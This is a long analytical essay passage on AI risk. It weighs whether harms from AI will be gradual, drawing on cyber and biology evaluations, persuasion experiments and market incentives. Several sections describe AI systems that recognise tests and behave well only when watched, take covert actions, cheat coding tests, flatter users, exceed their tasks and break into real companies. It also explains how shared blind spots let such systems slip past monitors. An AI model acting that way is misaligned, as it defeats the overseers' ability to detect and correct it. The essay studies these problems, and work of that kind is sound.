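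In a review of the public evidence, Epoch AI mentions sceptics who think the alarm about Mythos Preview was exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 does about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and no catastrophe followed its launch. This shows that a model can do well on such benchmarks without causing a disaster soon after its release. It is much weaker evidence about how close a disaster is, because few would occur even if models were just below the threshold for causing one. About three months after AISI's April report, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face.

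A warning also requires a test that is still hard enough to measure progress. AISI has a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, on which it limits each model to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. Even with it, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt. On the simulated network, where AISI allowed 100 million tokens, models were still improving when they reached the limit. An attacker who used more tokens than AISI allowed could therefore cross a threshold that no model had crossed in the tests.

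AISI's estimates of the trend have changed quickly too. In November 2025, it thought the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. Task length would grow by about 70% in six months at the November rate, and by about 140% at the February rate. AISI also points out that its view of the frontier changed with the second version of Mythos Preview, without any new release, so a government that tests each model only once, before launch, could miss an important improvement.

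### Biology, where half a success may hurt nobody

Someone who tries to make a dangerous pathogen and gets only halfway may hurt nobody and go unnoticed. If AI made such attempts more likely to succeed, researchers might have no known failed attacks to study. They would have to measure how much AI helps with safe tasks instead.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. Participants worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no chatbots. The others could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the classifiers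 that normally block dangerous requests.

Only four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). But for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the chatbot group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

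A small advantage at most steps and none at the end could mean that AI is still below a threshold, or that it helps beginners start experiments but not finish them. The trial was too small to distinguish the two. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. At the much lower rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. However, the upper end of their pooled estimate makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, at least for beginners with four hours of training in using them.

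Even the participants who finished did not show that they could make a virus by themselves, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and separated them from one another. A real attempt would have extra steps, each of which could fail.

Novices using AI models may also perform worse than the models do alone. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores on a virology troubleshooting test. Experts averaged 22%, while recent models working without a human scored 55% to 61%. In a separate study by the company Scale AI, novices using AI scored 28% on the test. If people get better at using AI, novices' scores could rise without any improvement in the models. A developer that tested only new models would miss this increase.

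A later study casts doubt on whether hands-on skill was the chatbot group's main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed one of the core tasks using participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the chatbot group had used materials and a method that could have worked, and 41% of them succeeded. The original data had pointed to hands-on skill because they suggested that 56 people had chosen suitable materials and only 12 of them (21%) had succeeded.

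The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so the others might not have done as well with the right plan. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how many of the others would have failed anyway. Still, they found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. If they are right, a temporary weakness in the models accounted for part of the barrier that had seemed lasting.

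Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks and compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark measures how well AI agents interpret experimental data, so it can't show what a beginner would achieve with their help. A new trial could change people's estimates of the danger a lot. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a fivefold benefit were found in the future.

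### Which risks have precursors

Whether a risk has useful warning signs depends mainly on whether partly successful attempts harm anyone, how many people make such attempts, and whether anyone measures the required ability in advance.

| What people can observe before serious harm | Examples |
|---|---|
| Smaller harms of the same kind | Phishing, faulty medical software, accidents with self-driving cars |
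| Rising ability in tests, with little or no harm | Long network attacks that few people attempt, help with making pathogens |
| Neither | Abilities nobody thought to test, a technique that suddenly strengthens models people have already downloaded, systems that behave well only during tests |

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of learning from failure fits phishing and faulty medical software well, and probably most everyday uses of AI. It doesn't fit AI help with pathogens, because people would have to act on test results or wait for an attack. If nobody has thought to test for an ability, even a government that wanted to act early would not know what to prepare for, which makes general defences more valuable.

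A risk can move from one row to another. Long network attacks would cause more small incidents if many criminals tried them with weak models, and a new test can reveal an ability that nobody had measured. People can also look for traces of an attempt before it causes harm. RAND (2026), an American think tank, recommends nine layers of defence against AI-assisted biological attacks, including systems that detect suspicious patterns across events that look harmless on their own. For example, an order to a supplier and a question to an AI company might each look ordinary, but someone with both records might see a reason to investigate.

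Such a system would let officials detect precursors that haven't harmed anyone. RAND warns that no single company, agency or country can build the shared infrastructure this requires, and that some of the safeguards will take years to build and test. It therefore advises against waiting until the risks are undeniable. This advice makes sense especially for threshold harm, because the evidence that convinces everyone might be a successful attack.

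### Whether materials and skill keep harm gradual

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack requires more than a model's knowledge. They say it also requires materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how, which is skill that people gain from practice and find hard to write down. They also suggest that trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the controls before an attacker does.

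Multiplying the chances of success at each step supports the normal-technology view on one point. Suppose AI made 29 of the 32 steps certain to succeed, but the other three depended on materials and equipment and each had a 20% chance. The whole attempt would succeed less than 1% of the time, however good the AI became. This is a strong reason to doubt that a high score on a biology benchmark means an attack is close.

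These barriers make harm less likely, but they don't make it gradual. If a careless supplier turned one of the 20% steps into a certainty, the chance of success would jump fivefold, from 0.8% to 4%. This could happen without any earlier attack to reveal how much protection that step had provided. People who defend a company's network face frequent real attacks, so they can learn which of their measures work. But a supplier that screens orders may go years without seeing a real attacker, so it needs to run tests to find out whether its screening would catch one.

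People disagree most about tacit know-how. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist quoted by the Hindustan Times, says that making a deadly virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. The article adds that nobody can learn from a textbook alone why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the term covers very different skills. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but need years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. They think the simplest kinds of misuse require only the basic skills. They cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who compete each year to engineer biological systems as evidence that these skills are common.

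Those numbers show that many people can do laboratory work, but degree students usually have teachers, and an attacker working in secret would have none. The trial is better evidence about people without teachers. Most participants failed the core tasks, which supports Imperiale. But more than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Some tacit skills seem to be a much weaker barrier than experts had assumed, while others seem to be a strong one. The strong barriers will last only as long as AI is bad at the troubleshooting that now takes people years to learn.

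### Early warning from tests

Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard into an early warning system, so that detecting a threshold doesn't depend on luck. In their September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology, they say its purpose is to track the present rather than predict the future. They also hope to use it to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement.

This plan is hard to reconcile with parts of *AGI is not a milestone*, which they wrote four months earlier. It called it a category error to test an AI system in isolation in a laboratory and ask whether it outperforms people at their jobs. The paper argued that researchers can't imitate the messy world outside convincingly enough, and that benchmarks encourage developers to chase scores without making their systems more useful. If so, a leaderboard might give false alarms about economic change, because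 an agent could pass every test and still fail in a real office.

Tests may be more useful for warning of danger than for predicting economic effects. An attacker needs to succeed only occasionally and may not care about side effects, whereas a firm needs an agent that works reliably with its customers and staff. A network simulation also resembles a real network more closely than an exam resembles a job. But laboratory tests can still overstate or understate the danger. AISI's simulation made attacks easier by leaving out defenders, while its token limits made models look weaker than they were. In biology, AI helped beginners much less in the trial than benchmarks had suggested.

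More realistic tests are also slower. One of the biology trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), says that four people took more than a year to set it up, that it cost $1.9 million, and that AI companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. Hong and colleagues published the results six months after the laboratory work ended. If open-weight models lag about four months behind the best closed ones, anyone could probably download a model about as capable as those in the trial by then.

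The METR article proposes running trials like this about twice a year and using quicker benchmarks for models released between trials. This schedule is reasonable when a developer can strengthen its safeguards after a worrying result. As the article acknowledges, it does not work when a release cannot be reversed or when the danger between trials is too great. The developer of an open-weight model would need the trial result before publishing the model. The article also advises companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are necessary, because recent safeguards probably took teams of engineers months to build.

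Governments are beginning to fund more of this work. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up medical research and ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The companies' money could pay for expensive trials, but because it may make up as much as two thirds of the lab's funding, the lab will need clear rules about publishing results the companies dislike.

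Relying on tests is already a partial departure from learning through deployment. Testing is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since they have always included audits before release among their safeguards. But they also conclude from their claim about deployment that people need not worry so much about how fast capabilities develop. With threshold harm, that speed matters because it determines how many months pass between the first alarming test and the first successful attack, and a slow trial is useful only if that gap is long enough. Fewer people also learn from tests than from deployment. Anyone who uses email can notice phishing, but only a few organisations could have known that Opus 4.6 had got halfway through a simulated network takeover.

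It is also unclear what Narayanan and Kapoor would let governments do about a bad test result. Helping hospitals secure their networks would fit the policy of resilience that the two propose. Delaying a model would be harder to justify, because they want a stronger case for restrictions imposed before there is clear evidence of harm, and a test shows only what a model can do. Narayanan told Cotra that compelling evidence from a trial of AI help with smallpox could warrant some kind of pause, so he seems willing to make an exception. A government would need to decide before the trial which result would trigger a pause, since the companies affected would have a strong incentive to dispute the threshold once a model had crossed it.

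## Whether deception hides the failures that matter

A test, or a trial in a minor job, gives useful warning only if a system behaves in it roughly as it would elsewhere. Usable feedback therefore requires small failures to resemble large ones. More precisely, it requires a system's behavior at low stakes to be evidence of its behavior at high stakes, so a system that would fail badly in an important job must be less likely to get through minor jobs without problems than a system that would not.

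Ordinary faults, such as the paperclip robot taking orders too literally, usually meet this condition. But if a system behaves well only while people are checking, its record looks the same as a sound system's. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. The system appears to follow its developers' intentions during tests and early use, then acts harmfully once it has enough power.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that leading models have already shown some deception. They call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", for developers to deal with before and throughout deployment. Critics answer that a system which behaves well because people are watching would pass every stage of a cautious rollout, so each stage would make users more confident without making them safer.

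### What a clean record proves

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a serious fault, and that a sound system never fails a trial. If a faulty system fails a share *f* of trials, the chance of a fault after *n* clean trials is

0.1(1 − *f*)^*n* / (0.1(1 − *f*)^*n* + 0.9)

If *f* is 1%, a faulty system has only a 0.7% chance of completing 500 trials without a failure, so a clean record lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to about 0.07%. If the same system recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those, it fails only 0.1% of trials, and 500 trials without a failure lower the probability of a fault only to about 6%.

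| Share of tests a faulty system recognises | Share of trials it fails | Chance of a fault after 500 clean trials | Clean trials needed to reach 0.07% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.07% | 500 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 6.3% | about 5,000 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 9.6% | about 50,000 |
| All | 0% | 10% | no number is enough |

More testing can make up for imperfect recognition, but only if the trials are independent. If five thousand variations on one scenario all contain the same clue that they are tests, they provide little more evidence than one trial.

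The table is too pessimistic about a system that can tell tests from real use but cannot tell minor jobs from important ones. Such a system misbehaves in 1% of real situations, starting with minor jobs, so a firm that uses it for 500 of those jobs has a 99% chance of a failure it could notice. Staged deployment works well in this case, but it doesn't help with a system that recognises high stakes, because that system would behave well in both tests and minor jobs. Nearly all the available measurements are about recognising tests, so they provide little evidence about the case that worries critics most.

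### How well models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 of real use. Their main score is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more likely to be an evaluation than a random real one, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

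A deceptive system with a score of 89% would still make many mistakes. Suppose its suspicion that it is being tested follows one bell curve in tests and another of equal width in real use. To mistake only 1% of tests for real use, it would have to behave well whenever it was even slightly suspicious. It could then misbehave in about 9% of real uses with a score of 76%, and in about 28%, roughly three times as many, with a score of 89%.

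Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The comparisons between models are also rough. Questions that work well on one company's models can understate another's ability by up to 8 percentage points, and the public transcripts probably differ from any company's real traffic.

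Some models mention being tested without being prompted. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the rate of such mentions rose from 20% to 80% during training. But a model that doesn't mention a test may still be aware of it. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, and Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview discusses the possibility that a model recognises a test without saying so.

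*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic document, which reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned. The model had talked about being in a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Those comments alerted the evaluator to the problem, but a later model that was equally aware and said less about it might get a good report from the same evaluator.

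### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A system's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes how the system behaves. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, mostly from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason, before acting, about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations unlike those used in training, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%.

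But o3's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Covert action became rarer when the researchers increased the model's awareness of being tested and more common when they reduced it. They concluded that this awareness might explain part of the improvement.

This matters because training also makes the remaining problem harder to see. Overseers running twenty independent trials would catch a model with a 13% rate at least once 94% of the time, but a model with a 0.4% rate only 8% of the time. The lower rate is good news if training removed the tendency, but if training partly taught the model to behave well in tests, overseers have lost most of their warning while some of the danger remains.

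Researchers provoked all of this behaviour by building scenarios that allow and often encourage misbehaviour. The results show what a model can do, but they are a poor guide to how often it does so with customers. Li and colleagues point out that a model that detects a test may also behave worse than it would in real use, because it has inferred that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

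There is less evidence from real use, and the failures it shows are more ordinary. Li and colleagues' transcripts include coding sessions in which agents took unauthorised actions, went beyond their task or deleted data. Somebody noticed these failures, since they ended up in a public collection. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests but hit real companies. None of these cases shows a system doing minor jobs well in order to be given a major one.

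The absence of such cases is mildly reassuring about current models, which don't seem skilled enough to hide every attempt. We can infer very little from it about a system that could. However, the critics can't treat a clean record as evidence for their view either. If no amount of good behaviour would count against their hypothesis, they need another way to test it, such as looking inside the model.

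### The engineering case

Narayanan and Kapoor think people looking for deception have several advantages, because they can examine the system's internals, use other AI systems to help, and add more layers of defence outside the model. They acknowledge that the value of examining internals depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

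In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Li and colleagues report that a simple classifier, trained on a model's internal activity, could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models they covered, scoring above 70% on their measure. So that activity contains at least some information about whether a prompt is a test, even if the model doesn't mention it. Other researchers have altered the internal signals associated with test awareness, which changed how the models behaved. Li and colleagues cite sources for this including Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7. A developer could use the method to suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested and then observe how it behaves.

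A model can recognise a test without planning to exploit it, though, and a classifier that detects this awareness doesn't show what the model will do with it. Outsiders also can't examine the internals of closed models without the developer's help, so regulators and customers benefit only from what the developer finds and chooses to disclose.

The best evidence for AI-assisted correction comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults in small open-weight models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research and proposing training methods that took about half an hour to run. The agents saw the resulting scores but not the test questions. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

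For deception, the best method closed 82% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Results for the other faults ranged from 26% for sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, to 96% for reward hacking, which is exploiting a flawed measure of success. The best method for each of the ten faults also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. The agents beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults the researchers had proposals for. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

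Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a much stronger system. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The researchers rejected any method that made the model more aware of tests, a sensible precaution given the results for o3.

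This strongly supports treating known, measurable faults as an engineering problem. But in this experiment, "deception" meant stating under pressure something the model privately knows to be false. A test can provoke that directly, but no comparable test exists for a system that waits for higher stakes before it deceives, and without one the agents have nothing to improve. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a problem their method doesn't solve, and acknowledge that their tests only approximate behaviour in real use. Their monitoring also caught cheating in 2.4% of the agents' attempts, though none of the methods they reported came from those attempts.

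*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that research by AI agents will contain systematic errors that nobody detects. Pressure to get good results would leave mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The errors might not resemble human ones, and agents built on the same model could all make the same mistake. This criticism applies mostly to research that can't be scored automatically, which is partly why Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had benchmarks.

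Shared mistakes also weaken layered defences. If three independent monitors each catch 90% of harmful actions, one harmful action in a thousand gets past all of them. If the monitors run on the same model and share a blind spot that covers 5% of harmful actions, at least 50 in a thousand get past. A fourth monitor of the same kind would hardly help, but a spending limit or a locked account would, because neither depends on anyone recognising the deception.

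### Control without alignment

Measures like these are central to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for safety. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they claim that controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and requires no scientific breakthrough. Control here means limiting what a system can do and checking what it does, whatever its goals are.

Besides monitoring and restricted access, "AI as Normal Technology" suggests making actions reversible, training systems to pass risky or uncertain decisions to a person, and using simpler, more reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones. It argues against having a person approve every action, because it expects that person to start approving actions without checking them, or the company to lose business to a less careful rival.

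A big advantage of this kind of control is that it doesn't rely on an AI's low-stakes conduct as evidence of how it will act when the stakes are high. If an AI can't transfer more than $1,000 without a second signature, the company doesn't need to know whether the AI's good behaviour is sincere. The two sides' joint advice to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned follows the same logic.

But Narayanan and Kapoor bring the assumption back in their account of adoption, in which people give a system important work after it has done minor work well. If the company raises the limit to $1 million after a year without problems, it is relying on the clean record. It could let the AI prepare larger payments and still require the second signature, but it would save less money, and the clean record would make the signature look like a waste of time.

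The AI Futures Project agrees that control could work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable or independent, so the disagreement is largely about how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor say that control is much easier if AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI themselves, especially if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. They offer two predictions, about forecasting and persuasion, as tests of their view of human ability.

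### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at geopolitical forecasting, particularly teams with simple tools, because such teams are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict.

The AI Futures Project sees no reason to put the limit of forecasting skill at the human level. In 1980, observers might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. By 2010, they would have chosen individual "superforecasters", people with exceptional records whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified, and by 2020, teams of them. But the group concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that there may not be much room left to improve. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can use better data and tools too.

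In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, its continuing comparison of forecasts by people and language models. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The superforecasters' combined forecasts scored 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. That summer, an AI system from the startup Mantic finished eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament.

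These results were consistent with the prediction when they came out, but they are a year old and don't cover 2026 models. Even if AI has since caught up with human forecasters, that wouldn't refute the prediction. To refute it, AI would have to clearly outperform on geopolitical questions a human team that could use its own tools. ForecastBench also includes questions about economics and other topics.

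Even a clear result on election forecasting would be only loosely relevant to controlling AI. A deceptive system would need to predict which of its actions people will check. That depends on the habits of a few overseers, and the system might have years of records about them. Election results depend on millions of people and on events that haven't happened yet, so an AI could be no better than a good human team at predicting elections and still be very good at predicting inspections.

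### Persuasion

The persuasion prediction covers only attempts to make people act against their own self-interest. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the largest relevant test, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with four experiments and almost 19,000 conversations. In most of them, British participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again.

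The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, they shifted agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours practising with the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points. No individual persuader reliably did better than the AI.

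The AI's advantage came mainly from volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied.

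In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, taken literally, has not been refuted. Agreeing with a policy isn't acting against one's self-interest, and giving up to £1 to charity is only a very mild case of it. They had already made this objection to an earlier study, in which the cost was a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity voluntarily. They also left open how much to allow for minor human limits such as impatience, and slow typing might count as one.

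But the results weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that speed gives AI a decisive advantage in chess but is irrelevant in most other areas. In text-based persuasion, speed and volume seem to account for most of AI's lead, and an AI will keep that lead in real use unless someone slows it down.

The prediction is also too narrow to support the argument about control. A deceptive AI would only need to convince its overseers that a warning was a false alarm, or that an extra permission would save the company money. It wouldn't need to talk them into harming themselves, because they could approve the request believing it was in everyone's interest.

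The experiments may exaggerate this danger. The participants were paid strangers with little at stake, and AI's lead was smaller with people who knew more about the topic. An overseer would know the subject and could check claims before deciding. AI's influence also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who returned 5 to 10 months later. The fading is more reassuring about elections than about oversight, because granting an AI permission can cause harm long before the person who granted it has second thoughts.

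The experiment with the slower AI suggests a simple safeguard. Companies could limit how much and how quickly an AI writes to the people who check its work. That would remove the AI's lead over expert debaters, but it would still be about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who shifted strangers' opinions by almost ten points in one short conversation.

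## Whether commercial demand for reliable AI fixes misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to limit what their AI systems may do, even though these limits cost money and some make the systems less useful. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predict that market forces will be the main reason people stay in control, since "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". A company that automates its purchasing doesn't want an agent that buys the wrong things, whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or ignored them. If customers refuse to pay for such agents, developers lose money until they fix them.

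Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies in some industries, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation, competed by neglecting safety. Customers couldn't judge how safe the products were, and companies left others to bear much of the cost of accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor say this competition ended when regulation made the companies pay for poor safety. So it matters a lot which AI faults customers can't check for, just as steamboat passengers couldn't inspect the boiler.

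### What customers have a reason to pay for

Customers will pay to fix a fault only if they notice it and it costs them something. Suppose a fault does $100 of harm per customer and a fix costs $20. If customers notice 90% of the harm and bear 90% of its cost, the fix is worth about $81 to them and the developer can charge for it. If either figure falls to 10%, the fix is worth only $9 to them, less than the $20 it costs, although it would still prevent $100 of harm.

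| | The customer bears most of the cost | Other people bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The customer usually notices | $81 (coding agents that cheat on tests) | $9 (Grok's abusive posts) |
| The customer rarely notices | $9 (flattery from GPT-4o) | $1 (wrong legal advice from a city's chatbot) |

Coding agents are the best example for the normal-technology view. Early in 2025, programmers complained that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that passed their tests without solving the problem, for instance by returning the exact answers the tests checked for. The programmers themselves suffered when the software failed in use. In May 2025, Anthropic claimed that its next models, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, were 65% less likely to take such shortcuts on tasks susceptible to them. The figure is the company's own, and it leaves about a third of the problem, but Anthropic responded quickly,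 within three months. An agent that cheated more subtly would be harder to catch, so the pressure to fix it would be weaker.

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, a fault that many customers enjoyed. The model praised terrible business ideas and applauded users who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It later explained that it had released the new version because it did well in trials with users, even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which probably rewarded flattery.

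The quick withdrawal is evidence that public embarrassment can get a fault corrected. But the embarrassment came from examples so extreme that people shared them as jokes, and milder flattery might have kept doing well in trials. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users protested that the company gave paying customers the old model back. Their reasons varied, but a common one was that they missed its warmth. Demand can push developers toward faults like this, as the high ratings for potentially harmful conversations with Claude also suggest.

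Grok's "MechaHitler" posts in July 2025 were a highly visible failure. Its developer, xAI, responded to the bad publicity by removing the posts, apologising and changing the chatbot's instructions. But millions of people kept using Grok, as the AI Futures Project noted. They had little reason to leave, because most of the harm fell on the people Grok abused. The US Defense Department announced its contract with xAI less than a week after the posts.

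About six months later, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and xAI then restricted the feature. The users who requested these images got what they wanted, so a company that listened only to them would have had no reason to restrict it.

New York City's chatbot for business owners gave advice that would have led them to break the law. A shopkeeper who followed it could have been fined, while the city, which was the customer, lost nothing directly and had no easy way to notice the errors. Journalists exposed the errors in 2024, but the city kept the chatbot online. OpenAI's agents have also harmed third parties. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists break-ins at Australia's Medicare system, a volunteer-run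 service for Ruby programmers and a German coding forum. Volunteers who have to clean up after an agent can't put pressure on its developer by cancelling a subscription.

### Self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that safety helps companies succeed commercially is a comparison of four self-driving car companies. Waymo expanded cautiously and published safety information voluntarily. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had worse results, Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax, and critics accused Tesla of using its customers as test subjects. Waymo became the leader, Uber sold its unit, and Cruise was about to close when they wrote the essay in April 2025. They think differences in safety partly caused these outcomes.

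The accidents that did the most damage to Uber and Cruise hurt pedestrians. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona, and the state suspended the company's tests. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a woman about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging. Cruise's passengers had not been harmed by the accident and might have kept riding. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

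Narayanan and Kapoor call the role of regulation in this history "small but helpful". That seems too modest, because they also say Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. The market rewarded the safer company mainly after a regulator had penalised the other for harming people who weren't its customers. Four companies are also too few to isolate the effect of safety. Waymo had a very rich parent, Alphabet, which could afford years of losses while Waymo proceeded cautiously.

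Waymo has continued to do well, and investors valued it at $126 billion in February 2026. But in December 2025 it recalled its software because its cars had illegally driven past stopped school buses. The fault could have hurt children getting off a bus, but passengers in the cars might not have noticed it and had little reason to report it. Austin's school district had recorded many of the incidents with cameras on its buses, and federal regulators were investigating.

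Tesla is the hardest of the four companies to fit into the argument, because its attitude to safety has not so far lost it the market. In August 2025, a Florida jury ordered it to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash that involved its Autopilot system. The award was large for one accident, but it was only about 0.25% of Tesla's 2024 revenue. Tesla had launched a robotaxi service in Austin two months before the verdict, and it was still the world's most valuable carmaker at the end of 2025.

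AI companies face weaker versions of the pressures that stopped Cruise. A US developer needs no licence to release a general-purpose model, so regulators have no licence to revoke. Harm from a chatbot is also harder to trace than harm from a car. Narayanan and Kapoor mention labels and certification, which could inform customers about faults they can't see, and liability, which could make companies pay for harm to other people. Their argument about market forces is much stronger with these measures in place.

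### Two years of demand for reliability

If customers are pushing developers to fix the faults that bother them, AI agents should be getting more reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they are, using 15 models. Narayanan's claim that accuracy has risen much faster than reliability is based on this study. Some tasks required web research, and others involved airline customers who wanted to change bookings or get refunds. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and simulated technical failures such as a website that didn't respond. They also asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

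To measure whether an agent gets the same result each time, they take the share of runs *p* in which it completes a task and calculate

(2*p* − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it, because the measure is deliberately separate from accuracy. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of the February 2026 version with 14 models, reports average scores from 30% to 75%.

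Consistency has improved little, although customers should notice and dislike inconsistency. An airline that refunds one passenger but not another in the same situation may lose money and goodwill. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. Agents also remained poor at identifying which of their answers were wrong, and on the research tasks some of the newest models were worse at this than older ones.

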